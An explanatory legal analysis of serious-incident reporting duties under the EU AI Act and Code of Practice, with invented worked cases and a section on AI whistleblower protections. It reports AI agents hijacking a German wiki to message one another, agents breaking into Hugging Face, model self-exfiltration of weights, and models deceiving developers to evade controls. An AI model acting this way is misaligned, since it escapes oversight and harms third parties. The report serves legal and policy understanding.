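DLA Piper reported broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many terms undefined or vague, making it hard for companies to build reporting procedures. The Commission's draft guidance clarifies some terms with lists and examples, but some of these created new uncertainty. To illustrate indirect causation, the Commission describes one person refused a loan after a faulty credit assessment. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) takes such examples as a sign that the reporting duty will be broad, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) concludes from the large-scale requirement that one-off rights violations are not reportable.

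Freshfields' reading fits the draft better, because the loan example appears in the part on causation and the Commission sets the threshold for rights breaches separately. A sentence in the final guidance could remove the doubt.

A related objection is that the same event may require reports under the AI Act, NIS2, the CER Directive and data protection law, each to a different authority. The Commission has so far pointed to the limits for sectors with equivalent duties and promised to explain the remaining overlaps later. Latham & Watkins expected further changes because the draft contained many placeholders.

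The Omnibus has also overtaken part of the text, which still names machinery as a product whose makers must report under Article 73.

### Why the definition fits models badly

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but Article 3(49) defines the term only for AI systems. The Commission acknowledges this gap in the draft. The gap matters because some of the most worrying things that can happen to a model harm nobody at the time. Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The provider loses control over who uses the model, perhaps permanently. But nobody has been hurt, no infrastructure has failed, and the provider's own copy still works, so the theft does not meet even the draft's test for property damage.

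The European Commission tried to close this gap in July 2025. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the four harms to models and add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. These include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model parameters, meaning that an outsider or the model itself takes them. The Commission justifies the addition by citing other duties in Article 55, on reducing systemic risk and protecting the model. The addition makes practical sense, but the category is not in the Act's own list, and the guidelines do not bind providers or the Court of Justice.

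Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) contains the same addition for signatories. It also says that harm to health can be mental, and that a signatory must report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. Each kind of harm has its own reporting deadline.

The Code's wording on cyberattacks is also broader than the guidelines'. The guidelines refer to breaches related to the model or its infrastructure, which most naturally means attacks on the provider. The Code covers any serious breach that the model's involvement led to, so an incident in which a model breaks into another company's servers falls more easily under the Code.

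The Code applies throughout a model's lifecycle, which the European Commission takes to begin with the main pre-training run. It is disputed whether the Act's research exemption covers events before a model's release. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank cep, argues that the exemption probably covers the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider that incident reportable.

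Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation, so a signatory that lost its model weights without further harm could argue that no serious incident had occurred under Article 3(49). That argument might succeed in court, but it would be risky, because the Commission has published the opposite view and checks signatories mainly on whether they follow the Code.

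Even the wider test does not cover a model that escapes its provider's control without a serious breach or measurable harm. In 2026, researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation it was filed under. TNW found no category or deadline that clearly fits. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also has difficulty placing the episode within Article 3(49). If the agents accessed the wiki unlawfully, that might count as a cybersecurity breach, though not necessarily a serious one.

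### Five invented events

The events below assume that the high-risk rules already apply.

A retail chain uses a CV filter on 40,000 applications. An audit finds that the filter ranked women below equally qualified men, so recruiters never saw thousands of the women's applications. This is a serious incident under the fundamental rights category, and the filter's provider must report it under Article 73, even though recruiters made the final choices from the list the filter gave them. The provider may have to report before the audit is complete. A gap in the monthly figures is only a reason to investigate, but if the gap remains among applicants with similar qualifications, a causal link is reasonably likely. If the filter had misjudged only one woman, she might still have a legal claim, but the provider would have nothing to report under the draft.

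A hospital's dosing software recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. A doctor prescribes it, and the patient spends a week in intensive care. This meets the definition of a serious incident because the doctor used the software for its intended purpose. But such software is usually a medical device, and Article 73(10) of the AI Act limits reports under the Act for these devices to breaches of fundamental rights. The injury falls under the reporting rules for medical devices.

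If the doctor had asked a general chatbot instead, the exception for medical devices would normally not apply. Article 73 would not apply either, unless the chatbot's provider intended it for a high-risk use. But if the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider would have to report under Article 55, because the model's wrong answer seriously harmed someone's health.

A power company's AI controller disconnects a district for twenty minutes before engineers restore the supply. This is probably not a serious incident under the AI Act, because the disruption was reversible and nobody was hurt. The company may still have to notify the authorities under NIS2, which covers severe operational disruption even if it is temporary. The event would be a serious incident under the AI Act if the controller had repeatedly chosen poor districts for disconnection. The European Commission's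 examples of reportable rights breaches include a nearly identical case, in which a system uses a proxy for household income to choose whom to disconnect.

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot about his despair for several weeks and then takes his own life. The chatbot has no high-risk use but runs on a systemic-risk model, so any duty to report the death would arise under Article 55. The fact that he used the chatbot does not show that the model contributed to his death. If he had only discussed recipes with it, there would be nothing to report. But if the model encouraged him or discouraged him from seeking help, its provider should suspect a causal link and report the death. An earlier depression would not rule out such a link, because the test is only whether he would have died without the model's replies. The provider would also struggle to argue that such conversations were unforeseeable,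 since people often confide in chatbots.

The decision is hardest when the model gave sensible replies at first and worse ones later. The records may never show what difference the replies made. The Code still favours a report, because suspicion with reasonable likelihood is enough. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

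In the last event, the dosing software makes the same tenfold error at another hospital, but a pharmacist notices it and the patient receives the right dose. No harm occurred, so this is a near miss and Article 73 requires no report. The hospital may still have to alert the market surveillance authority under its Article 26 duties as a deployer. The authority can learn of a near miss this way only if the hospital recognises a risk in the software rather than treating the error as an isolated mistake.

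### Whether near misses should count

The software was equally dangerous in both hospitals. Organisations that collect AI incidents disagree on whether such cases should be classified together. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events, while the OECD and the EU AI Act define incidents by harm that has happened. The OECD calls events that could have caused harm "AI hazards". California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. But it requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so on this point it is narrower than the EU's Code.

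The main argument for counting near misses is that they give earlier warning. If pharmacists catch 95% of the software's tenfold errors, there will be an average of 19 near misses before the first error reaches a patient, and a 60% chance that pharmacists catch all of the first ten. An authority that receives only reports of harm would learn of none of these near misses. The European Commission lists early warning as the first aim of Article 73, and that aim is hard to meet if reports arrive only after an injury. The argument is even stronger for models, because a provider cannot undo the loss of its weights.

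Near misses are limited as evidence because the errors that pharmacists catch are likely to be the obvious ones, such as a tenfold dose. A dose that is 40% too high may go unnoticed more often. A count of near misses could therefore direct attention to the faults that people already handle well.

Opponents can also argue that reporting near misses would produce too many reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that high numbers of alerts already burden the people who review them. The Code of Practice defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise", but sets no threshold for how likely the harm had to be. Every dangerous request that a chatbot refuses might meet that definition. A duty to report them all would make the important cases hard to find, and a company that searched its logs carefully would have more to report than a careless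 competitor. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's unsolved problems.

Providers could draw the line by whether a planned safeguard or luck prevented the harm. If a filter blocks a dangerous answer, the provider can simply count the case. If the answer gets past every filter and a user happens to notice the error, the provider has learned that its safeguards do not cover this fault. A pharmacist who catches a wrong dose falls somewhere in between, since hospitals employ pharmacists partly for this purpose but software makers should not rely on them.

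The Act's current text leaves little room for counting near misses as serious incidents. Article 3(49) covers an event that "leads to" harm. By contrast, NIS2 covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption, and the AI Act's own definition of a widespread infringement, a breach affecting people in several Member States, includes conduct that is merely "likely to harm" them. EU legislators evidently know how to include potential harm when they want to. Adding near misses to Article 73 would probably take an amendment, since guidance could hardly do it.

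Signatories to the Code are expected to use near misses but don't have to report each one separately. Hennis identifies three measures under which a provider considers near misses when identifying systemic risks, and may have to reassess its safety framework or update its model report because of them. If a serious incident occurs, Measure 9.2 also requires the provider to include in its report any connected patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. The AI Office therefore receives some of the earlier evidence, but often only after the harm it might have helped prevent.

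## Filing the report: deadlines, contents and evidence

A provider must report a serious incident within fifteen days of identifying it, or within two days for some kinds of harm. It may still know very little about the cause by then, so the AI Act accepts an incomplete first report. The Act also restricts what the provider may change in the system before telling the authority. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, while the Act does not.

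### Deadlines for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. At the latest, the provider must report within 15 days after it "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The timing must also reflect the incident's severity, so a provider that has the main facts on day three should not wait until day fifteen.

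If someone has died, the report is due within ten days at the latest. In such cases, the duty to report immediately begins as soon as the provider or deployer suspects a causal relationship, which is a lower threshold than reasonable likelihood. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement".

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several Member States. Either the people affected must be in at least two Member States other than the one where the breach took place or the responsible company is based, or the same operator must commit the same breach in at least three Member States at the same time. According to the European Commission's draft guidance, the two-day reporting limit applies only if the breach is also a serious incident.

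A provider would have up to 15 days to report a discriminatory CV filter used in one country, but may have only two if employers in four countries use it. Discrimination usually takes longer to establish than a power failure, so a provider that sells across the EU would be wise to prepare a short first report to send before it finishes its analysis. For infrastructure, the draft likewise recommends sending an initial report if the provider cannot yet tell on day two whether the disruption is irreversible.

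### When the clock starts

The Act does not define awareness, which could tempt a provider to delay its report. Since a serious incident requires a causal link, the provider could argue that it becomes aware of one, and the fifteen days begin, only once it has proved the cause.

The argument is weak because the provider must report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and the fifteen-day limit applies "in any event". That limit would achieve little if it started only when the provider had proof of the link. It is safer to count the fifteen days from the day the provider learns of the harm and of facts that connect it to the system.

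The rules are less clear about when the deployer's knowledge counts. "Where applicable" could mean that the provider's time starts to run when the deployer notices the incident, even if the deployer has not yet told the provider, or, more narrowly, that the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer has to file the report itself. The draft guidance is inconsistent. Its summary of the deadlines counts from the provider's awareness, but its passage on infrastructure refers to the "provider/deployer".

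The narrow reading seems fairer, since otherwise a provider could miss a deadline before it had heard of the incident. It also gives the words a purpose, because a deployer sometimes has to file. Under the draft, a deployer that identifies a serious incident should inform the provider within 24 hours. If the provider does not reply within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's obligations. A court could still choose the broad reading, so providers should count from the date the deployer became aware of the incident, if they know it, and require prompt notice in their sales contracts.

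### Deadlines for general-purpose models

Article 55(1)(c), which act legal quotes, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay". The EU AI Act's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events for providers* applies this to incidents that result from a model's development as well as its use. Neither gives a number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets deadlines for its signatories, which largely match those in Article 73:

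| Harm | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

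The Code's deadlines run from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which can be much later than the day it learns of the harm. For example, a company may read about a death in the newspaper and find out a month later that the person had been using its chatbot. The Code also allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances", which it does not define.

After the initial report, a signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Article 73 requires a complete report to follow an incomplete one but sets no deadline for it. A signatory may include similar incidents in its reports on the first incident, provided it meets the first incident's deadlines. It must keep its documentation for at least five years.

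The Code's deadlines do not bind a provider that has not signed it. However, the AI Office would probably use them to judge "undue delay", since no other EU text quantifies the term for models. The Office has already begun to use its powers over model providers. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

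### The template for models

The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission said the template would promote consistent and transparent reporting. The template's fields follow the nine items in the Code. The entries below are for an invented case in which an intruder copies a model's weights on 3 May 2027 and the provider discovers the theft on 7 May.

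| Required information | Example entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates, or best estimates | 3 May 2027, for about four hours |
| 2. Harm and victims | Loss of control over the weights; no known injuries |
| 3. Chain of events | Intruder used an employee's stolen password to reach the storage server |
| 4. Model involved | Name and version |
| 5. Available material on the model's involvement | Server access logs and network records |
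| 6. Provider's response | New passwords, isolation of the server, report to the police |
| 7. Recommended response by the authorities | Ask hosting companies to look for copies |
| 8. Root cause, including the model's outputs and any failed safeguards | Storage server did not require a second login step |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | Similar login attempts in April |

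The first seven items belong in the initial report, which is due by 12 May. The signatory reports to the best of its knowledge and states what information is missing. The other two items can follow as the investigation produces results, but the final report must cover all nine.

The eighth item, a description of the outputs that led to the incident, does not suit this case well because the model produced no output when an outsider copied its files. The provider can only describe the failed safeguard. The seventh item is useful because the provider often knows better than the authority where a stolen model might turn up.

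If the provider files on 12 May, its first intermediate report is due by 9 June. If it then resolves the incident on 20 June, its final report is due by 19 August. Under the Code, "resolved" means the signatory has taken measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A theft of model weights can therefore count as resolved while the thief still has them.

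Act legal would have expected a clear field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without one, an official who opens the second of four reports could mistake it for the final one. Providers can avoid this by stating the report's status in the text.

### The form for high-risk systems

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has five sections and asks for the report's status.

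The first section contains administrative details: the receiving authority and its reference number, the date of the report, when the incident happened, and when someone detected it. The provider also ticks a box for the kind of harm, gives the expected date of the next report, names the person filing, and lists any reports it has made under other laws. The second section identifies the AI system by its registration number in the EU database, name, intended purpose and software version.

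The third section describes what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. It also covers the number of users affected, who was operating the system, what remedial action followed, and who first reported the problem. The fourth section contains the provider's preliminary findings, its first corrective steps and the investigations it still plans. In a final report, the provider also gives the root cause here and states whether it has reviewed its risk assessment and still considers it adequate. The last section is for general comments.

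Several fields need more work before the Commission adopts the form. One is for the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability". A company could enter the day its lawyers decided that the incident was reportable, but the Article 73 deadline runs from awareness of the incident itself. The form also has a field for the number of users the fault affected, but none for the number of other people it harmed. In a hospital, the users are doctors and nurses, so if two of them used software that injured forty patients, the provider could correctly enter "2". The form also has no box for a widespread infringement, which shortens the deadline to two days.

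More helpfully, the form lets a provider close a case as "Final (Non-reportable incident)", with reasons, so a provider can report a suspicion and later explain why it was wrong. According to the form, filing it is not a conclusion that the system failed or contributed to the incident. The person filing must still affirm that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge, so the form protects only honest mistakes.

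### Where the report goes

Under the draft guidance, a provider that does not know exactly where the incident occurred reports to the national authority for the deployer's business location. Article 73 refers to authorities in the plural, so a provider whose system causes harm in three countries should expect to report in all three. Each authority must then notify the Commission.

Under Article 75(1a), reports on systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision go to the Office instead. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which added that paragraph, applies paragraphs 2 to 9 of Article 73 to these reports with the necessary changes, so the deadlines and the rules on evidence stay the same.

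Article 75(1a) redirects only the provider's report. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must still inform the relevant market surveillance authority under Article 26. If a model developer sells its own CV tool to a supermarket chain in Spain, the developer reports to the AI Office, while the chain informs the Spanish authority. The Office has to pass the information only to the provider's own Member State, and the chain's report partly makes up for this if the chain recognises the incident.

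### Notices under other EU laws

Under Article 73(10) of the Act, makers of AI medical devices, or of AI safety components for medical devices, have to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. They send these reports to the national authority the Member State has chosen for this purpose.

Article 73(9) limits reports in the same way for systems listed in Annex III if equivalent EU reporting duties apply. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes such provisions as a way to reduce overlapping obligations and reporting fatigue. The Act refers to "providers that are subject to" equivalent duties, but under the draft guidance the limit depends on whether the AI systems are subject to them. The draft then applies the limit to the whole category of critical infrastructure.

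The Act's wording would require a supplier of control software with no equivalent duty of its own to report any serious incident. The draft would largely exempt such a supplier, but the Act is the binding text, so the supplier should report.

Where the reduction does not apply, one event can require several notices with different deadlines. Suppose an intruder copies 50,000 CVs from a large energy company and tampers with its hiring software, which then rejects most women who apply. The software's provider reports the discrimination under Article 73. The energy company, as the employer, normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of the stolen CVs under Article 33 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

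If the attack also counts as a significant incident under the NIS2 Directive, the energy company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than a month after that notification. Critical entities under the CER Directive also have 24 hours to report incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service or could do so. Banks and other financial entities report major computer incidents on standard forms under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance.

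These notices go to different authorities. The data protection authority wants to know whose data the intruder took, and the market surveillance authority wants to know why the software rejected women. A company can use the same timeline of events in every notice, but filing one does not necessarily satisfy the duty to file the others.

### Preserving the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that may affect later analysis of the causes.

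Read literally, this covers only changes made as part of an investigation, so an urgent repair might fall outside it. The draft guidance closes that gap by requiring prior notice of any change that could impair the authority's assessment. Its examples include software updates, replaced hardware and new settings, if they affect components involved in the incident. Overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and editing log files can also count.

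The provider has to inform the authority but does not need its permission to repair the system, so it can save a copy, send the notice and make the repair on the same day. The copy should include the exact software version, its settings, the inputs it received and the outputs it gave. Saving the outputs is necessary because some AI systems give different answers to the same input, so running the saved version again may not reproduce the error. If the system keeps learning from new cases, the provider must also save the system's state before it learns from any more.

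Other parties hold some of the evidence. The deployer may delete its logs after six months, and a developer that licenses a model to the provider may retire the version involved in the incident. The provider should ask both to preserve the evidence they hold.

### A death linked to an emergency-dispatch system

Suppose that in January 2028 a Finnish company launches software that analyses emergency calls and ranks them by urgency, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. The software is not a medical device and runs on a language model that the company licenses from another developer.

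On Saturday 4 March 2028, a woman in Porto calls an ambulance because her husband has chest pain. The software gives the call low priority, the ambulance takes 47 minutes, and the man dies. On Sunday, the ambulance service reviews the call, notices the low priority and stops using the software. The service informs the company on Monday 6 March.

The latest date for the report is ten days later, on 16 March. On the broad reading of "where applicable", it would be 15 March, because the ambulance service knew on Sunday. But neither date should matter, since the company must report as soon as it suspects a link, and the low rating is enough for it to suspect one on Monday.

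Other customers still use the same version, 4.2, so the company also has to act quickly to protect their callers. On Monday it saves version 4.2 with its settings and logs, and asks the ambulance service to keep the recording. It then sends its first report, saying it will return to version 4.1, and does so an hour later. Seven weeks later it sends the complete report.

| Part of the form | First report, 6 March | Complete report, 28 April |
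|---|---|---|
| Status | Initial; next report expected by 28 April | Final (reportable incident) |
| Kind of harm | Death | Death |
| What went wrong | Low priority for a caller reporting chest pain | Version 4.2 cut off the start of some sentences, so the word "chest" was missing |
| Link to the death | Suspected; the ambulance took 47 minutes | Probable; a cardiologist estimates that the delay cut the chance of survival from 70% to 20% |
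| Other calls | Number not yet known | 31 of 9,400 calls rated too low; no other deaths found |
| Corrective action | Return to version 4.1 for all customers | Repaired audio filter; new tests with recordings of real calls |
| Risk assessment | Review under way | Previous assessment inadequate because it did not cover missing words; now revised |

If the company had waited for proof, it would have missed the deadline by weeks, because the cardiologist's estimate did not arrive until April. An early report would have done little harm even if the suspicion had been wrong. If the recording had shown that the caller never mentioned chest pain and that the rating was reasonable, the company could have closed the case as non-reportable and explained why.

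If an engineer had rushed to fix the fault on Monday morning and overwritten version 4.2 with a new version, the company could not have replayed the 9,400 calls through the faulty version and might never have found the other 31 errors. The authority would also have had to rely on the company's own account of what the old version did.

The company could also have sent the report to the wrong authority. Its usual contact is probably the Finnish authority, but the report should go to the Portuguese one because the death occurred in Portugal. If the company had developed the language model itself, the report would have gone to the AI Office instead. Article 73 does not provide that a report to the wrong authority meets the deadline, so the company should identify the right recipient for each country before selling there.

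## Reports from whistleblowers

A provider writes its own incident report, so the authority reads only what the provider noticed and chose to include. A company can correctly state the root cause requested on the reporting form without mentioning that an engineer warned of the fault months earlier, that managers skipped a test to meet a release date, or that someone first logged the incident as minor. Employees often know these things, and Article 87 of the AI Act protects them, along with many others who work with a provider, if they report a breach in one of the permitted ways.

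### Warnings that OpenAI left out

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them.

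On 31 August, OpenAI answered questions about the break-in from Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas. In a letter of 29 October, described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), Casar and other House Democrats pointed out that the answer did not mention the warnings. An earlier letter from Casar's office raised reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during tests. No OpenAI document had confirmed or denied these reports, though an engineer who worked on the tests could probably do so in one message.

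OpenAI later acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the break-in, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The emails do not prove that better monitoring would have stopped it, but a supervisor who knew about them could ask who read them and why nothing changed.

### Who the EU rules protect

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's general law on whistleblowers, to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. According to Koivula and Koch's guide, published by the Future of Life Institute, the Directive has explicitly covered such infringements since 2 August 2026. Before then, it protected a report about AI only if the facts also concerned another area it covers, such as product safety or data protection.

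The Directive protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including employees, contractors, suppliers, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who have since left. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and individuals who help with the report. It does not protect support organisations. Citizenship does not matter. According to Koivula and Koch, an engineer outside the EU qualifies if EU law governs the employment contract, and so does someone based in the EU with a foreign contract.

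Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and shows a breach. They keep their protection even if the investigation finds no breach. This matters especially for high-risk systems, because Article 87 already applies but most of the rules a provider could break do not yet. Suppose an engineer reports in 2026 that a CV tool has no monitoring plan. On the Commission's reading of the dates, the provider does not need one yet. The engineer could argue that the mistake was reasonable, since even lawyers disagree about the dates, but would have a stronger case if the facts also suggested a breach of data protection law.

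### Internal, external and public reports

Organisations with 50 or more employees must have an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to a public authority, or use both channels at once. The authority must respond within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

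The Directive sets stricter conditions for protecting people who go to the press or post their evidence online. Usually, they must first have reported to the company or an authority and received no adequate response in time. They can skip that step if they reasonably believe that the public faces imminent danger, that the authority is colluding with the company, or that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation. Member States have implemented these rules differently, so workers should get legal advice before going public.

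If an employer dismisses, demotes or otherwise penalises someone who has made a protected report, the employer must show that the report was not the reason. This helps the worker greatly, because the employer holds most of the evidence about its reasons. A worker who wins can get the job back with full back pay. The Directive also prevents employers from removing these rights through a contract, so a confidentiality clause cannot block a protected report.

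Whistleblowers' protection still depends on national law. All Member States had adopted legislation by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found shortcomings in several countries, including in protection against retaliation. When they wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet designated anyone to receive reports about AI.

### The AI Office's reporting channel

*Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the AI Office opened its own channel at the end of November 2025. The channel accepts reports about providers of general-purpose models and about AI systems that the Office supervises, such as a CV tool built on its maker's own model. Reports about most other systems should go to national authorities.

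According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, a person can write in any EU language, attach documents and remain anonymous. Through a secure inbox, the AI Office can ask further questions, and the whistleblower can answer them and follow the report's progress without giving a name. The inbox solves a common problem with anonymous letters, which investigators cannot reply to. Pingen gives the Office's time limits as 7 and 14 working days for the early steps and three or six months for the later ones.

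The public can use a separate complaints tool, but not anonymously. The page about the whistleblower channel mentions people professionally connected to providers as possible users, while the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page also includes people connected to deployers. The broader description makes more sense, because a recruiter who uses a biased CV tool every day may notice the fault before anyone at the company that made it.

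For the channel's first eight months, the Directive did not yet explicitly protect people who used it to report breaches of the AI Act. The Directive treats a report to an EU body like one to a national authority. Even so, Koivula and Koch, writing before August 2026, expected reports through national authorities to carry the strongest protection. The Commission does not seem to have published any figures on the channel's use, so outsiders cannot tell whether reports made through it have led to any investigations.

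### California's law and the proposal in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced models, but it covers fewer people. Its special rules apply to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A safety tester qualifies, but a salesperson who hears from a customer that the model has helped someone plan an attack probably does not. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct.

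Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, criticise SB 53 for protecting safety disclosures only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. This is accurate for warnings about danger, but the law also protects covered employees who report a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about catastrophic risk. These employees do not have to show that anyone is in danger.

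SB 53 is more demanding than the EU rules in some respects. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported, while the Directive allows three months for feedback. From 2027, California's attorney general must also publish anonymised information about whistleblower reports each year.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in 2025 with support from both parties. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Democratic Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

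| | EU Directive | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Employees; the 2026 amendment adds contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of law, a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
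| Who can receive the report | Employer or authority; the public under conditions | Employer, attorney general or federal authority | Employer, Congress or federal authorities |
| What a worker can win | Reinstatement and back pay | Court orders and legal costs | Reinstatement and double back pay |

The federal bill would cover security weaknesses that the EU rules on incidents leave out. If a developer keeps a model's weights on a poorly protected server, that is at most a near miss until someone copies them, so the developer has no serious incident to report. The bill would protect an employee who reported the weakness itself, whereas in the EU the employee would have to argue that the weakness breached the provider's cybersecurity duty under Article 55 to be protected.

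### OpenAI's exit agreements and later dismissals

In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared came from conduct that was still legal.

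Anonymous whistleblowers soon took the dispute to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that senators then asked OpenAI about its employee agreements and about staff warnings that it had rushed safety tests.

Later disputes have mostly concerned dismissals. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and said her objections had played no part. Without access to OpenAI's internal discussions, she would struggle to prove that they had. Under the EU Directive, the company would have to prove its explanation if her objections counted as a protected report.

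Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study AI risks, in their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He said the only reason he was given, orally and without details, was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety groups. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts and OpenAI's reply that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

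Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, she said she had opened it by accident, through access the company had failed to remove, and had reported this within minutes. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, and his article takes their side. In their October letter, House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared and with whom, and gave it until 13 November to answer.

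The public evidence does not show who is right, but it shows a limit of the existing laws, which protect reports to particular recipients. A researcher who confides in an outside evaluator may have no whistleblower protection in California or the EU, even if everything the researcher says is true, because the evaluator is neither the employer nor an authority. In the EU, the conversation might at best count as a public disclosure, which must meet stricter conditions. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring chose a recipient covered by both laws.

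### How an authority should handle a tip

Suppose a company sells a CV tool built on its own model. In March 2028, an engineer tells the AI Office anonymously that, at several employers, the tool has ranked women below equally qualified men. She says a manager changed the incident's classification in the internal record from "serious" to "minor" in February, and that the company never reported it.

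The Office should first work out how many people could have known this. If only five employees had access to the record, a request that cites its number would narrow the company's suspects to those five. A request for every incident closed as "minor" in the past year, with the full editing history, would reveal much less. The Office should never show the company a document that the engineer sent, because a visible username or an unusual crop could identify her. It can ask her through the inbox which details only a few people know.

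Evidence may disappear before the Office finishes checking. Employers that use the tool must keep their logs for only six months, so logs from February could be gone by September. The Office can order the company to retain its records, but the order will also warn the company. The order should therefore cover a broad period and several products, and reach the company before or with the first questions. Requests to employers need the same care, since employers may contact the company.

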